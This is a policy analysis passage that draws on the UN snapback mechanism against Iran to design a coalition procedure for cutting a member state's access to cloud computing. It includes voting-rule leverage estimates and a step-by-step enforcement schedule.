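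To start the process known as snapback, a state in the deal only had to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief, which required nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member in the deal could start the process and then veto that resolution. The right to use snapback expired on 18 October 2025.

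Iran had two reasons to think that complying might not protect its sanctions relief. First, the resolution did not define significant non-performance. FDD (2020), an American think tank critical of the deal, notes that this left the judgement to the accuser. Second, the United States could withdraw its own sanctions relief without using snapback, and it did so in May 2018, when it left the deal citing national security. By 2020 inspectors were reporting that Iran had broken a wide range of its commitments. Iran had other motives too, but a government that has already lost much of a benefit has less reason to keep meeting the conditions attached to it.

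In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback despite having left the deal. Its legal argument, which the United Nations (2020) circulated, was that the resolution had permanently fixed the list of participants. Most Council members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. A coalition that adopts a reversed veto should therefore state whether a member loses the right to use it when that member stops meeting its own commitments.

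France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, submitted the required draft. The draft's one operative paragraph would have decided that the old sanctions "remain terminated", according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that nine members voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A second attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions returned when the 30 days ran out.

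Snapback restored the sanctions on paper, as its designers intended, but getting states to apply them was harder. Russia told the Council that there were no legal, political or procedural reasons to use it. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), the accusers first had to exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure. Iran's ambassador called the vote "hasty, unnecessary and unlawful" and recognised no obligation to implement it. A compute supplier would have less of this trouble, because it can stop its own service without asking other states to help.

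It is hard to say whether the threat of snapback restrained Iran before 2025. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June of that year, so nobody can attribute its later decisions to the Council's votes alone.

A coalition can use the same method without letting one state decide. Suppose ten members vote on whether an accused member keeps its access to compute. Each has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to punish a real breach and a 20 per cent chance of wanting to punish an innocent member. Access is worth 50.

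| Voting rule | A guilty member loses access | An innocent member loses access | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only if seven vote for it | 65% | 0.1% | 32 |
| Cut unless seven vote to keep access | 99% | 12% | 43 |
| Cut if any one member objects to continued access | almost 100% | 89% | 5 |

Requiring seven votes to stop the penalty instead of to start it raises leverage from 32 to 43. Snapback, where one objection is enough to end access, eliminates leverage because an accused member would almost always lose its access whatever it had done. The last column assumes that every innocent member faces a complaint. If only one in ten does, the single-objection rule gives leverage of about 46 and the seven-vote rule about 49. A club that lets one state end a benefit therefore has to make unfounded complaints rare, and an undefined breach clause makes them more common.

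### A schedule for one member

In a hypothetical coalition of eleven states, members rent computing from American cloud companies. One member gets computing worth 60 a year. Of that, 10 goes to hospitals, emergency services and utilities, which leaves 50 that the coalition can withdraw. In return, the member has agreed to report every training run above a certain size, admit inspectors, and not resell computing time to companies on an agreed list. Complying costs it 30.

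| Step | Rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (day 0) | An unreported large training run, a sale to a listed company, or a refusal to admit inspectors | The member splits a large run into jobs below the limit |
| Fact-finder (days 0–21) | Three technical experts, drawn by lot from a standing list, decide whether a breach occurred | The cloud company gives them incomplete records |
| Notice (days 21–28) | The member receives the finding and has a week to correct the breach | The member uses the week to copy out its models and data |
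| Partial cut (day 28) | The company stops 30 per cent of the unprotected computing, unless seven of the other ten members vote against it | The government passes the whole loss on to private companies |
| Full cut (day 60) | The company stops the rest of the unprotected computing if the breach continues | Another supplier fills the gap |
| Appeal (days 28–56) | Separate judges can overturn the finding; the partial cut stays in force until they rule | The member wins after its companies have already lost customers |
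| Restoration (within three days) | The experts certify that the member has met a written list of conditions, and the company restores access | The company has rented the machines to someone else |
| Protected users (throughout) | Hospitals, emergency services and utilities keep their computing | The government runs forbidden work through a hospital's account |

The triggers are events that somebody can check, unlike "significant non-performance". The experts should also look at jobs together if they share data or an owner, since otherwise a member could easily avoid the triggers by splitting a run. None of the three experts should come from the accusing state, the accused state or the supplier's country. The member should keep its own sealed copy of the usage records so the experts don't have to rely on the cloud company's version.

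The accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. Three weeks may be too slow if a dangerous training run is already under way. The experts should be able to pause that run for up to a week on strong evidence, without interrupting the member's other work. They could also limit large data transfers during the notice period, though this would inconvenience customers not involved in the breach.

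The partial cut would cost the member 15 a year, half of what complying costs, so it is unlikely to work unless the member expects the full cut to follow. The coalition should apply it first to the government's own ministries and agencies, so that officials feel the loss before the public does, unlike in Hungary. Before the full cut, the coalition also needs its other suppliers to promise not to take on the member's unprotected work. It can't get that promise from suppliers outside the coalition, so this step is the most vulnerable to hedging.

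Waiting also weakens the penalty. The member keeps all its computing for 28 days and 70 per cent of the unprotected part for another 32, so it loses about 43 in the first year instead of 50. With p at 0.8, it will comply only if r is below about 0.1, whereas with an immediate cut it would comply if r were below 0.2. The delay is worthwhile if the experts, the vote and the appeal lower r by more than the difference between these limits, which seems likely if the alternative is one official's decision.

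If the judges rule for the member, it should receive extra computing time and money from the supplier's deposit. Neither will fully compensate a company that has missed a product launch, which is a reason to keep the first cut small. If the judges miss their deadline and still have not ruled by day 60, the member would lose its remaining access but keep its claim to compensation, so that a late ruling cannot delay the full cut indefinitely.

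The conditions for restoration should depend only on the member's own conduct. Turkey can't complete its return to the F-35 programme until another country agrees to take its S-400s, and Russia claims a say in the transfer. While the member is cut off, the company can rent the idle machines to others for a few days at a time. That will earn it less than a long contract, and the coalition may have to pay the difference.

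In their draft, Scher and colleagues ask members to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A hospital needs a firmer guarantee, so the schedule sets aside protected computing in advance. Protected accounts should run only approved programs and should be unable to train large models. A hospital would therefore need permission before using a new diagnostic tool, and somebody has to answer such requests within days, even during a dispute.
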